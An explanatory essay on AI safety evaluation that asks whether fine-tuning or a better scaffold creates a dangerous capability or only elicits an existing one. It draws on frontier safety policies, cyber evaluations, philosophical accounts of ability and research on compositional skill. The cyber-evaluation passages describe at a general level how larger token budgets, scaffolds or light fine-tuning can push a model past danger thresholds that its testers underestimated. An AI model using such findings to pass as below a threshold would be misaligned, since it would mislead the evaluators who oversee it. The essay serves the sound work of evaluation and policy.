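# When recombining existing skills should count as a new dangerous capability

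## The question and why the answer matters for safety decisions

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Many of these companies have promised stronger safeguards if a model does well enough on the tests. But developers and outsiders keep training a model and writing better software to run it in after it is tested, so a model that failed in the spring may pass in the autumn. Someone then has to decide whether the model has gained a new dangerous capability or people have only learned how to use one it already had.

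A model might consistently pass when evaluators test it on each step of a hazardous task separately and tell it what to do, but fail when given the whole task. It might start in the wrong place, lose track of what an earlier step produced, or continue from a bad intermediate result without detecting the error. The developer might then declare the model below its danger threshold and release it. Some months later, someone could train the model a little further or put it inside better software, and it could then complete the whole task using only steps it could already do when it was released.

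*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce published research, describes a "composition gap" in ordinary, harmless work. On one optics task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for getting the experiment to run but only 41.9% for validating the result. Explaining how a change made after testing can close such a gap requires some vocabulary.

### The terms

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts. "Base model" here means the model before the training step under discussion, though many researchers use the term only for a model fresh from its first training on text. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on examples of the task done properly, adjusting the weights until the model's output resembles them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of learning from worked examples, a grader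 scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models trained this way learn to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes, which is close to what the model in the story lacked.

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model. Without changing the model's weights, it can supply tools and memory, call the model repeatedly, or pass parts of the job to helper agents. The choice of scaffold can make a large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games was 62.7% in a minimal scaffold, where the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. Its best score was 99.9% in a scaffold that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, which also cost less. OpenAI's *How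 two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes part of an earlier, lower score for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to software that discarded the model's oldest observations as its working memory filled up.

People disagree about how to interpret such results. The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize holds that one score shows how models compare under identical conditions and the other shows how well this model does with the features its maker designed for it. If the task were hazardous instead of a puzzle game, this disagreement would matter for safety decisions.

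Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance, which evaluators do by prompting carefully, sampling many attempts, building a scaffold or fine-tuning. Two of these methods are the same changes that made the model in the story succeed. People call fine-tuning elicitation when an evaluator does it before a test, but an improvement when a product team does it afterwards. This inconsistent naming causes much of the confusion over "new" capabilities.

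The tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says their purpose is to determine what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish. It counts an impressive skill as a dangerous capability only when the skill weakens a real constraint on a believable route to harm.

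A frontier safety policy is a company's published account of how it will test its most advanced models for severe risks and what it will do if they turn out to be dangerous. METR, a research group that helped to invent the idea, counted twelve of these policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Only seven include a stated intention to elicit a model's full capabilities during testing.

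### What crossing a threshold costs

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, Critical, it must have safeguards in place even during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until the right safeguards existed.

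By 1 September, further evidence and testing had led OpenAI to move from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra meets the threshold "with the right tools and access". It also says that OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks and limited who could use its strongest cyber abilities. The new monitoring alone added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

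If a developer's model turns out, months after release, to be able to complete a hazardous task, at least three decisions depend on how people describe what happened.

### Was the earlier evaluation wrong, or has it gone out of date?

If the fine-tuning was cheap and well known at the time of the evaluation, and the people the evaluators were worried about could easily have done it, then the verdict was wrong when the developer published it. Every other verdict reached by the same method is then in doubt too. If the better scaffold did not exist yet and nobody could have been expected to build it, the verdict may have been right at the time but no longer holds. This second problem has a much milder remedy, which is to date results and test again.

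Cyber testing provides a fairly clear example of the first kind of failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the security firm Irregular gave models far larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the full budget cost around $10 on average, which would not deter a serious attacker. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, and notes that such a shift could move it past a threshold. The model is not retrained between the two budgets, so anyone who took 5% as its limit was wrong from the start.

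However, evaluators sometimes accept a low result deliberately. In other tests, AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, knowing that this understates what models can do, because without the cap the newest models succeed too often to be measured and compared. A result can also be too low without changing the conclusion. In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the company's safety policy, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team conceded "significant under-elicitation" in earlier tests, but argued that the model had been so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to push it past them.

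That defense is reasonable when the distance is large, but it looks much weaker for a model that had already passed every step. In a passage of its framework quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If so, each "below threshold" verdict rests partly on an assumption about how much capability the testers failed to elicit.

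### Must someone test the changed system again?

If the change created a capability, the old results do not cover it and new tests are clearly needed. If it only made an existing capability easier to use, a developer may feel justified in keeping the old rating. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for the company to publish a new risk analysis when it publicly releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. Whether an old model in a new scaffold needs a new analysis can therefore depend on how someone interprets that phrase.

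OpenAI faced a version of this choice in September 2026 with "dots", always-on agents that run GPT-6 Astra in a new scaffold. Dots follow up on work by email and chat, and often delegate to helper agents. OpenAI described them as "built on existing model and agent capabilities". It repeated many tests of whether the system stays within its instructions, and tested it with malicious emails. For dangerous capabilities, it applied Astra's existing ratings to dots: Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry.

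The cyber rating had little room to change, because Astra was already at the top level. In biology, there is still a Critical level above High, and part of its definition, as METR quotes it, concerns a model connected to tools and equipment. An agent that mostly handles office work probably does not bring a model any closer to that level. But carrying over the rating depends on that assumption, and the same reasoning would be much riskier for a scaffold built to run a laboratory.

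### Who answers for the result?

A model's developer may have no connection to the person who later changes it. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, a small firm fine-tunes them, and the resulting model has a dangerous capability. If fine-tuning only elicited that capability, the company released something dangerous and the firm merely uncovered it, but if fine-tuning created the capability, the firm is responsible for making it.

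Both views have awkward results if held strictly. The "elicited" view could make the developer answerable for whatever anyone does with its weights, however much effort and expertise they put in. The "created" view would let a developer release a model one easy step short of danger and bear no responsibility when somebody takes that step. The OpenAI passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests a middle position. OpenAI's testers try to approximate what the expected attackers could extract, including through fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. This makes the developer responsible for testing for foreseeable changes. It doesn't settle what the modifier is responsible for, because OpenAI's commitment covers only its own testing.

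### Three things that can be new

People who argue over whether a capability is new are often talking about different things. One is a component skill, a single operation that the model could not perform before, even when told to. Another is the ability to combine components by choosing the right operations, putting them in order, and feeding the result of one into the next. A third is the practical effect on people who want to do harm, who may now be able to do something they couldn't do before, or do it faster, more reliably or with less risk of discovery.

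Evaluators can measure skills and their combination separately, at least roughly. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that even the expert-level challenges test specific skills in isolation. AISI therefore also built a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 linked steps, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges and was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model. But because Mythos Preview was a new model rather than an old one with a better scaffold, and had also improved at the isolated challenges, we cannot tell from this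 result how much of its success came from stronger skills and how much from better chaining.

The practical consequence can differ from both. CSIS describes each actor as climbing a ladder, with some rungs already in place (money, training, materials, access) and a gate at the height where the harmful outcome becomes feasible. AI may add a rung without getting the actor to the gate. In one study the primer cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on finishing a multi-stage task. Those models are now old, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones, but it does show that AI can help with the written part of a task without helping people complete it.

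Conversely, the consequences can change greatly with nothing obviously new inside the model. In the earlier illustration, the model could already combine the steps 5% of the time before it improved to 30%. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 14 attempts at the lower rate for a better-than-even chance of at least one success, and two at the higher rate. For an attacker who can retry in private, the improvement saves some time and money. If each failure may set off an alarm, the improvement could determine whether the attack is worth trying at all.

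The attacker's expertise matters just as much in the case of the model that passed every step but failed the whole task. An expert who knew the right order could have used the original version for each step and combined the results, so the later version is mostly a convenience for them. But it may give a novice the one thing they lacked, the ability to combine the steps. As the case is described, none of the model's component skills are new. It is harder to tell whether its ability to combine them is new, because the original version may have failed the full test either because it lacked that ability or because the evaluators hadn't found a way to elicit it.

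## What it means to say that a model has a capability

To decide whether the original model could already combine the steps, we first need to know what it means for a model that failed the test to have the ability. Scores alone aren't enough to tell, because a model can fail a task it is able to do because of a badly worded prompt, and it can pass without having the ability if the answers were in its training data. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several definitions, and whether the model in the story had the ability depends on which one we use.

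### Succeeding when it "tries"

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from the old idea that, for people, being able to do something means you would succeed if you tried. In their version, a model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries". The conditions include the prompt, the method for choosing each word of the output, and any simple software around the model.

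They say a model "tries" to do X when attempting X is the best explanation of its output, and they offer a test for this. Their definition doesn't assume that models have intentions. If a model asked for 23 + 34 is adding, then changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt also tells the model to reply "57" to everything, it will get 23 + 34 right but still answer 57 when the numbers change, so it wasn't attempting addition. A model can also pass this test and get the sum wrong, in which case it tried and failed.

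This condition keeps lucky or accidental successes from counting. Harding and Sharadin cite a language model that scored well at judging whether a conclusion follows from some premises. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples researchers wrote where the shortcuts fail.

An evaluator who follows their procedure runs many versions of a task under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and calculates the success rate on the rest. Refusals are discarded, so they don't count as evidence of inability. The procedure also separates two effects of prompting. Solved examples in the prompt help get the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed at a task it is already attempting.

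Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests mostly makes attempts rarer, so on this view the chatbot keeps the ability. But if the training worked so well that no prompt could ever produce an attempt, most people would say the ability was gone, even if the chatbot would still succeed if it tried. The same problem comes up with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the philosopher Keith Lehrer's example of someone with a pathological aversion to red candy, who would take a piece if they chose to but can't bring themselves to choose it. To fix the problem, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some action the model has a realistic chance of taking would lead to X.

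Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so fine-tuning produces a different model. But if the fine-tuning needed very little computing compared with the original training, they take its success as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They treat a simple scaffold as one of the conditions, but they count a scaffold that chains many model calls in complex ways as part of a new model.

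In the running case, the original model was probably trying, since it worked toward the goal before going off course. Its failure is therefore evidence that it lacked the capability, but only under the conditions the evaluators used. The model had the capability at release if a better prompt would have made it succeed reliably, but if it needed an elaborate scaffold, the capability belongs to a new system.

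A prompt could also contain the complete plan, and then the person who wrote it has done the combining. The test for trying helps here, since evaluators can change the task so that the plan no longer fits and see whether the model adapts or keeps following it. A harder problem is that "some set of conditions" doesn't limit how long anyone may search for the right conditions.

### Matching a function or containing a circuit

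Other definitions don't involve the idea of trying. Under one of them, a model f has a capability if it behaves approximately like a target function g on inputs from a stated domain A, which researchers write as f|A ≈ g. For example, g might be addition and A all pairs of whole numbers below a thousand.

By this definition, the original model had the capability for each step over the domain of prompts that name the step. It lacked the capability for the whole task over prompts that state only the goal, and the later version gained that capability. The definition is precise, but it describes only how a model currently behaves. Two models that fail the whole task equally often are classified the same way, even if one would succeed with one more sentence in its prompt. We could widen the domain to include better prompts, but then we would have to say which ones.

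Under another definition, a model has a capability if it contains a circuit for it, meaning a part of the network that carries out the relevant computation. A model can add, for example, if it contains any circuit that adds, even if that circuit is inactive when someone asks for a sum. In the running case, the capability was old if the original model already contained a circuit for choosing and linking the steps and later training only made the model use it.

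This is probably closest to what people mean when they say a capability was in the model all along, and it could help predict what fine-tuning might bring out. But evaluators have no dependable way to search a large model for such a circuit, and failing to find one wouldn't prove that there isn't one.

### Latent and absent capabilities

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who propose the Master Key Hypothesis, offer a definition that is easier to apply. They say a model has a capability when its average score over a range of questions and prompts is well above a baseline and stays there when the wording changes slightly. They also distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. Steering means adding numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs, to push it toward some behavior without changing its weights.

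Their experiments show how much a judgment about whether a model has a capability can depend on the method used to test for it. They compared a 4-billion-weight model's internal activity before and after its developer had trained it to reason and follow instructions, then added a translated version of the difference to a related 14-billion-weight base model. The larger model's score on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, while the version its developer had trained scored 67.8%. All the models were already prompted to reason step by step, so anyone who had tried only that kind of prompting would have concluded that the base model lacked the extra ability.

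Starting scores can also be misleading. On a set of grade-school math problems, Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights scored 5.8% when asked for just the answer, and the 9-billion-weight version scored 3.0%. Steering the models toward step-by-step reasoning raised the smaller one only to 9.5% but the larger one to 60.1%. This matters for safety because, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains, a latent capability may look exactly like an absent one in ordinary testing, yet people with little data or computing power may be able to bring it out.

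If the model in the story needed fine-tuning, it lacked the capability at release under Balasubramanian and colleagues' distinction. Harding and Sharadin would take the same fact as evidence that the capability was present, provided the fine-tuning took little effort. Their view seems more useful here, because whether a method changes weights or internal activity is a poor guide to how hard it is to use. The steering in the mathematics experiment, for example, required no training of the larger model but depended on earlier training of the smaller one. Balasubramanian and colleagues themselves call their definitions "functionally incomplete".

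### General ability and being able to act now

Philosophers also distinguish having an ability from being in a position to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a trained tennis player at the service line, racket in hand, with an equally good player who is miles from a court and has no racket. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability, meaning that she could serve right now. General abilities persist while nobody uses them, much as a vase stays fragile when someone packs it in bubble wrap, a comparison that Vetter makes in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*

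Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to a model behind a perfect content filter. The model and filter together can't produce the harmful output, but the model keeps its general ability to do so. A developer that offers a model only through its own website may care mostly about the specific ability. A developer that plans to publish the weights, or worries that they will be stolen, has to care about the general ability, because anyone who gets the weights can remove the filter.

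If the model in the story failed because it had nowhere to store the result of an earlier step, adding a memory file seems like giving a player a racket. If it failed because it had never learned to check intermediate results, fine-tuning it to do so seems more like giving the player lessons. A scaffold that prompts the model to check its work after every step is somewhere between the two.

General abilities also vary in how widely someone can exercise them. A player who can serve only on a windless day with a good racket has a narrow form of the ability, and the original model may have had a similarly narrow ability to complete the whole task. The philosopher Romy Jaster, whose account appears in the encyclopedia, allows for this variation by proposing that someone has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. This replaces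 a yes-or-no question with a success rate, but someone still has to decide which situations are relevant.

### Why the definition needs a limit on effort

If we say that a model already has any capability that further training could bring out, the word "latent" no longer distinguishes a model that could be made dangerous in an afternoon from one that would need months of training in a data center. Under this rule, a model that completes a hazardous task after fine-tuning had the capability all along. But every trained model began as a network of random weights, and further training enabled it to translate French or break into a computer. By the same rule, the random network could already do those things, and so could every other network of the same design.

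Allowing unlimited attempts has much the same result. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that language models give a nonzero probability to a huge range of outputs, so asking what a model could conceivably produce rules out very little. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores the question and picks every token at random. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, its chance of producing one particular 20-token answer is 1 in 10^100. Nobody would say the program is able to answer the question just because it could produce the answer.

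The opposite extreme is to count only what a model can do without any help. By that definition, the larger Gemma model can't do grade-school math, because it scored 3.0% when asked for just the answer. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its score to 66.6%. A usable definition therefore has to allow some help and specify how much.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give an exact version. They define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring the outputs. They then ask for the shortest computer program that, with access to a model's weights θ, reaches a score of at least δ on that task. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or some extra weights, along with the code to apply them. If C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest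 such program, the model is "(b, δ)-adaptable" to the task when

C(T, δ | θ) ≤ b

where b is the budget, measured in bits.

Before any adaptation, three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school math problems. A 4,358-bit program raised the score of one of them, the openly available Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. That program contains about as much data as a short paragraph of plain text. If we set the required score at 70%, Olmo 3 32B lacks the capability when the budget for program size is zero and has it when the budget is 4,358 bits, starting from the same weights.

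Other models needed much larger programs. Before its developer trained it further, SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, reached its best score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model itself, so calling this ability latent would be generous.

A budget also solves the problem of the random network. The best score Vergara-Browne and colleagues got from a randomly initialized Olmo 3 7B was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the same design after its initial training on text. Without a budget, a program big enough to hold a complete trained model could make the random network appear to succeed by replacing it with that model.

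A system has a capability, relative to a task distribution, a success rate and a budget, if someone can get it to succeed at that rate on tasks drawn from that distribution without exceeding the budget. Evaluators have to choose all three. The tasks should resemble the real situations they worry about. The success rate can be low if one success would do great harm. The budget has no natural value, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to pick one. For safety purposes, it depends on whom the evaluators are trying to guard against.

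Program length is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, and a one-paragraph prompt might take months to discover. A safety evaluation would do better to state its budget as computing, data, expertise and number of attempts.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so experiments can only show that some length is enough. An evaluator can therefore prove that a model has a capability at a given budget, but a finding that it lacks the capability means only that nobody has yet found a method that fits the budget.

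Li and Liu have a similar idea, "accessible support", which is the set of behaviors a model can practically produce within limited resources. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviors within that set more reliable, and creation if it enlarges the set. They pay special attention to tasks, like the running case, in which a model must get through a series of unlikely or unstable intermediate states. They think making successful outputs more likely can't by itself ensure that the model does so. The model may need software that searches over partial solutions or checks each intermediate result before it continues, and they consider adding such software closer to creation.

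Whether the set of tasks a model can do has grown depends on what resources we first assumed an attacker had. If we assumed only a prompt and a few attempts, adding a checker brings a new task within reach, unless we also expected any competent attacker to write one, in which case the model could already do the task. So if one person with public tools could have got the original model to complete the task in a weekend, the model had the capability, given those resources, on the day of its release.

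### Is this still a fact about the model?

Defining capability relative to a budget seems to make it depend on people. If someone publishes an effective scaffold, or the price of computing halves, more people can get the model to complete the hazardous task. But the model's weights haven't changed, so it would be strange to say that it has gained a capability.

This objection finds support in *Capabilities* (Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, 2024), a general theory of the concept for fields from medicine to defense. It treats capabilities as dispositions, like the solubility of salt, and holds that a thing can't gain or lose a disposition without changing physically. Harding and Sharadin likewise distinguish the claim that a model can write malware from the claim that inexperienced programmers can write malware using it. The second might be true when the first is false, and a critic could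 say that a budget confuses the two.

A capability can be a fact about a model even if it depends on stated conditions, as many physical facts do. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at around 70°C on the summit of Everest, but its boiling point at a given pressure is still a fact about water. Similarly, for a given task and set of tools, a model's weights fix the best score it can achieve at each level of resources. People only decide which resource levels concern them. Cheaper computing lets an attacker afford a higher level, and a newly published scaffold may reveal that the model can achieve a score nobody knew was possible.

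This works only if evaluators state the method as well as the amount. Donoway and colleagues measure how much generalizable information a model absorbs from fine-tuning, and show that the result can differ between training procedures even with the same model and data.

Beverley and colleagues also make capabilities depend on people more than the objection allows. They call a disposition a capability only if some person, group or other organism has, or once had, an interest in its being used. A screwdriver can lever open a paint can whether or not anyone wants it to, but on their account this becomes one of its capabilities only when someone has an interest in using it that way, even if the screwdriver itself stays the same.

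The objection does hold for the effort of discovery, because an attacker who can download the right scaffold doesn't have to invent it. A group that couldn't get the original model through the task in March might manage it in June with the same weights if someone had published the scaffold in between. The group would have gained an ability even though the model had not. This would have to count as a change under a policy about what novices can do with the model, but not under one about what the model can do at a large budget.

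## Having every component skill without being able to combine them

The model in the running case may have failed the whole task because passing a test of each step rarely means succeeding at it every time. Suppose a task has ten steps, any error ruins the result, and success at each step is independent of success at the others. If the success rate is the same for every step, the chance of completing the task is that rate raised to the tenth power. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the task about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time, and at 99%, about 90%.

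An evaluator who tested only the steps would see a good model become slightly better, while one who tested only the whole task would see it go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, and might well report a new ability. So before deciding that a model has learned to combine its skills, we need to know how much of the change comes from better reliability at the separate steps.

### What the arithmetic of chains leaves out

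The same calculation can be run backwards, to find how long a task a model can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the number of steps H at which a model with success rate p per step falls to an overall success rate s:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing about 693. This calculation assumes that the success rate stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, and their experiments show how far real models depart from it.

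In one experiment, models had a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it had both the knowledge and the plan it needed. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, the accuracy of even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right, that would have taken 69 turns.

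Part of the reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers rewrote a model's earlier answers to contain more errors, its accuracy on turn 100 fell, and larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In another test, the researchers measured how many steps a model could complete in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors were independent, those figures would correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, a difference that few single-step tests would detect.

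These models were given the plan. In the running case, the model also has to work out the order of the steps, which multiplying success rates doesn't account for. If a model performs every named step perfectly but always starts in the wrong place, multiplying its success rates gives a predicted score of 100%, but its true score is zero.

The assumption that steps are independent can also mislead when the order is known. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) considers a task in which a model builds a list by inserting one number after another. Suppose each list has ten numbers, and the model always gets the seventh insertion wrong and the others right. It averages 90% per insertion, so if the steps were independent it would complete about 35% of lists (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), but it completes none. If the model instead failed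 every insertion on a tenth of the lists and none on the rest, it would also average 90% per insertion but would complete 90% of lists.

The paper's general result is that how much component training can guarantee about a whole task depends on the error rate on components and on how well the situations in that training match those that come up during the whole task. Even with a perfect match, the whole task can still fail at a rate as high as the component error rate times the number of steps, and a poor match makes this worse. Evaluations have the same problem, because evaluators who test each step on clean inputs they prepared themselves learn little about how the model will handle the messy output of its own previous step.

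Current models still do worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that simulates events in three-dimensional worlds. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, running in the company's Claude Code scaffold, scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences. Astra declined least when it ran in OpenAI's coding scaffold, Codex CLI. These scores don't separate errors in carrying out steps from errors in connecting them.

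### Research before 2025

In the 1980s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and others argued that neural networks only learn associations, so they can learn parts without learning to combine them. A person, by contrast, can use a new verb in any sentence as soon as they learn it. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that a network must translate into actions. "Jump twice", for example, becomes two jumps.

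When the researchers held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network got 99.8% of those commands right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on verbs like "walk" and "run" in every kind of combination. The best network got only 1.2% of the combined "jump" commands right, although about a tenth of its 100,000 training trials had been practice at "jump". Adding a few combined "jump" commands to the training helped much more than that repetition had, with 8 different commands raising the score to 38.3%, 16 to 77.8%, and 32 to 88.4%.

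In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied where multi-step reasoning goes wrong. They drew each problem as a computation graph, with arrows from each intermediate result to the results that depend on it. This let them separate local errors, where a model miscalculates from correct inputs, from propagated errors, where it calculates correctly from wrong inputs. In GPT-4 and a fine-tuned GPT-3, propagated errors usually outnumbered local ones. The models could mostly do single steps, but few results deep in the graph were fully correct.

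Dziri and colleagues also argued mathematically that such models may fail on long problems. If a model makes an error with probability ε at each step, and recovers from an error with probability at most c per step, its chance of being right on a very long problem can't stay above c/(c + ε). With no recovery, that limit is zero. But a model that errs on 1% of steps and has a 9% chance per step of recovering would settle at a 90% chance of being right, however long the problem. They assumed that c was tiny because they thought of recovery as luck, so their argument is much weaker for a model that checks its work.

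Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, were more optimistic about larger models. They modelled each piece of text as requiring a few randomly chosen skills, and relied on the observation that making a model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves its avoidable prediction error. On their assumptions, after a tenfold increase a model should be at least as good at pairs of skills as it previously was at single skills, and after another tenfold increase it should be that good at groups of four. Training data can't contain most of these groups, since a thousand skills make more than ten billion groups of four. A model that could handle even a tenth of them would have to combine skills in ways it had never seen.

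*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea. It picked a topic and several language skills at random, such as metaphor and a form of logical inference, and asked a model to write a few sentences on the topic using all of them. GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of combinations of two skills but only 29% of combinations of six, taking the best of three attempts and using GPT-4 itself as the grader. If the skills had been independent, its score on pairs would imply about 83% for six, so fitting the skills together in a few sentences was evidently harder than using each one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 28% on pairs to 2% on triples.

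A year later, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on text that GPT-4 had written to demonstrate these skills. Training on one skill at a time raised the model's success at single skills from 52% to 87%, but its score on pairs fell from 17% to 15% and its score on triples fell from 2% to zero. When they added texts that combined two or three skills, its score on triples rose to 24%. It also began to combine four skills successfully 8% of the time, though it had seen no examples of such combinations.

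The researchers kept some skills out of all the combined texts, so the model was trained on them only one at a time. Its success rate at combining three of these skills still rose from 4% to 37%, compared with 5% after training on single skills alone. They concluded that the model had learned a general "meta-skill" of combining skills. If that holds more widely, harmless training in combining skills could help a model perform a hazardous combination it was never trained on. The evidence for this is limited, because all the skills concerned language and reasoning in short texts. Single-skill training alone raised the success rate of a second model, Mistral 7B, from 8% to 20% on the same kind of triples, so better component skills are sometimes enough to improve combination.

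### When examples of the parts get in the way

In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models and found that putting worked examples of each part of a task in the prompt usually made the models worse at the whole task.

The tasks used invented symbols so that the models couldn't have learned the tasks in training. In one task, a star in front of two words meant "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them meant "swap them". Given "Rich Humble" with both symbols, a model should answer "Proud Poor". The prompt contained some examples with only the star, some with only the hash sign and a few with both, all in random order.

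More examples with both symbols improved the models' accuracy, but more examples of the separate operations generally lowered it. For the 13-billion-weight Llama, going from 2 to 30 examples of each operation lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on average. The models often matched the question to examples that shared one of its symbols and then performed only that symbol's operation, so each extra example of one operation made this mistake more likely.

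Examples that showed the intermediate result didn't reliably solve the problem. One model correctly turned "Grow Respect" into "Shrink Disrespect", but when it should only have swapped the words, it also reversed their meanings again and got "Respect Grow". It worked better to number the steps in every example and put question marks in place of the missing step in examples of a single operation. With 30 examples of each operation and two of the combination, this was more accurate than the plain prompt for 11 of the 12 models. The 65-billion-weight Llama went from 63.4% to 75.7%, and a small DeepSeek model from 58.2% to 75.1%.

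Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the numbering should help. The number of whole-task examples that guarantees success grows in proportion to the number of steps if the learner doesn't use the task's breakdown into steps, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps if the learner is given the step each example belongs to.

The numbered prompt required no training and very little effort, so if capability means what a model can do within a set budget of training and effort, these models could already combine the operations at the higher rate. An evaluator who filled the prompt with examples of the individual operations would have underestimated the models. Liu and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of the time, and current ones may not be so easily confused.

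### Counting rare successes

Suppose a model fails the whole task on its first attempt, and on its second. It might be unable to combine the steps, or it might do so once in a thousand attempts. Researchers distinguish these cases with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

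A model with a success rate of 0.1% per attempt has a pass@1 of 0.1%, but its pass@1,024 is about 64%.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that succeed. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard unbiased estimator instead works out how often a random selection of k of the n attempts would include a success:

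pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. If one of four attempts succeeds, there are six ways to choose two attempts, and three of those contain only failures. The estimate of pass@2 is 50%, whereas the simpler formula gives 44%. Researchers calculate this for each problem and average the results.

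The order of those operations matters. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that a model solves every problem once in a thousand attempts, or that it always solves one problem in a thousand and never solves the rest. In the second case, the model would solve no more problems with 1,024 attempts at each than with one.

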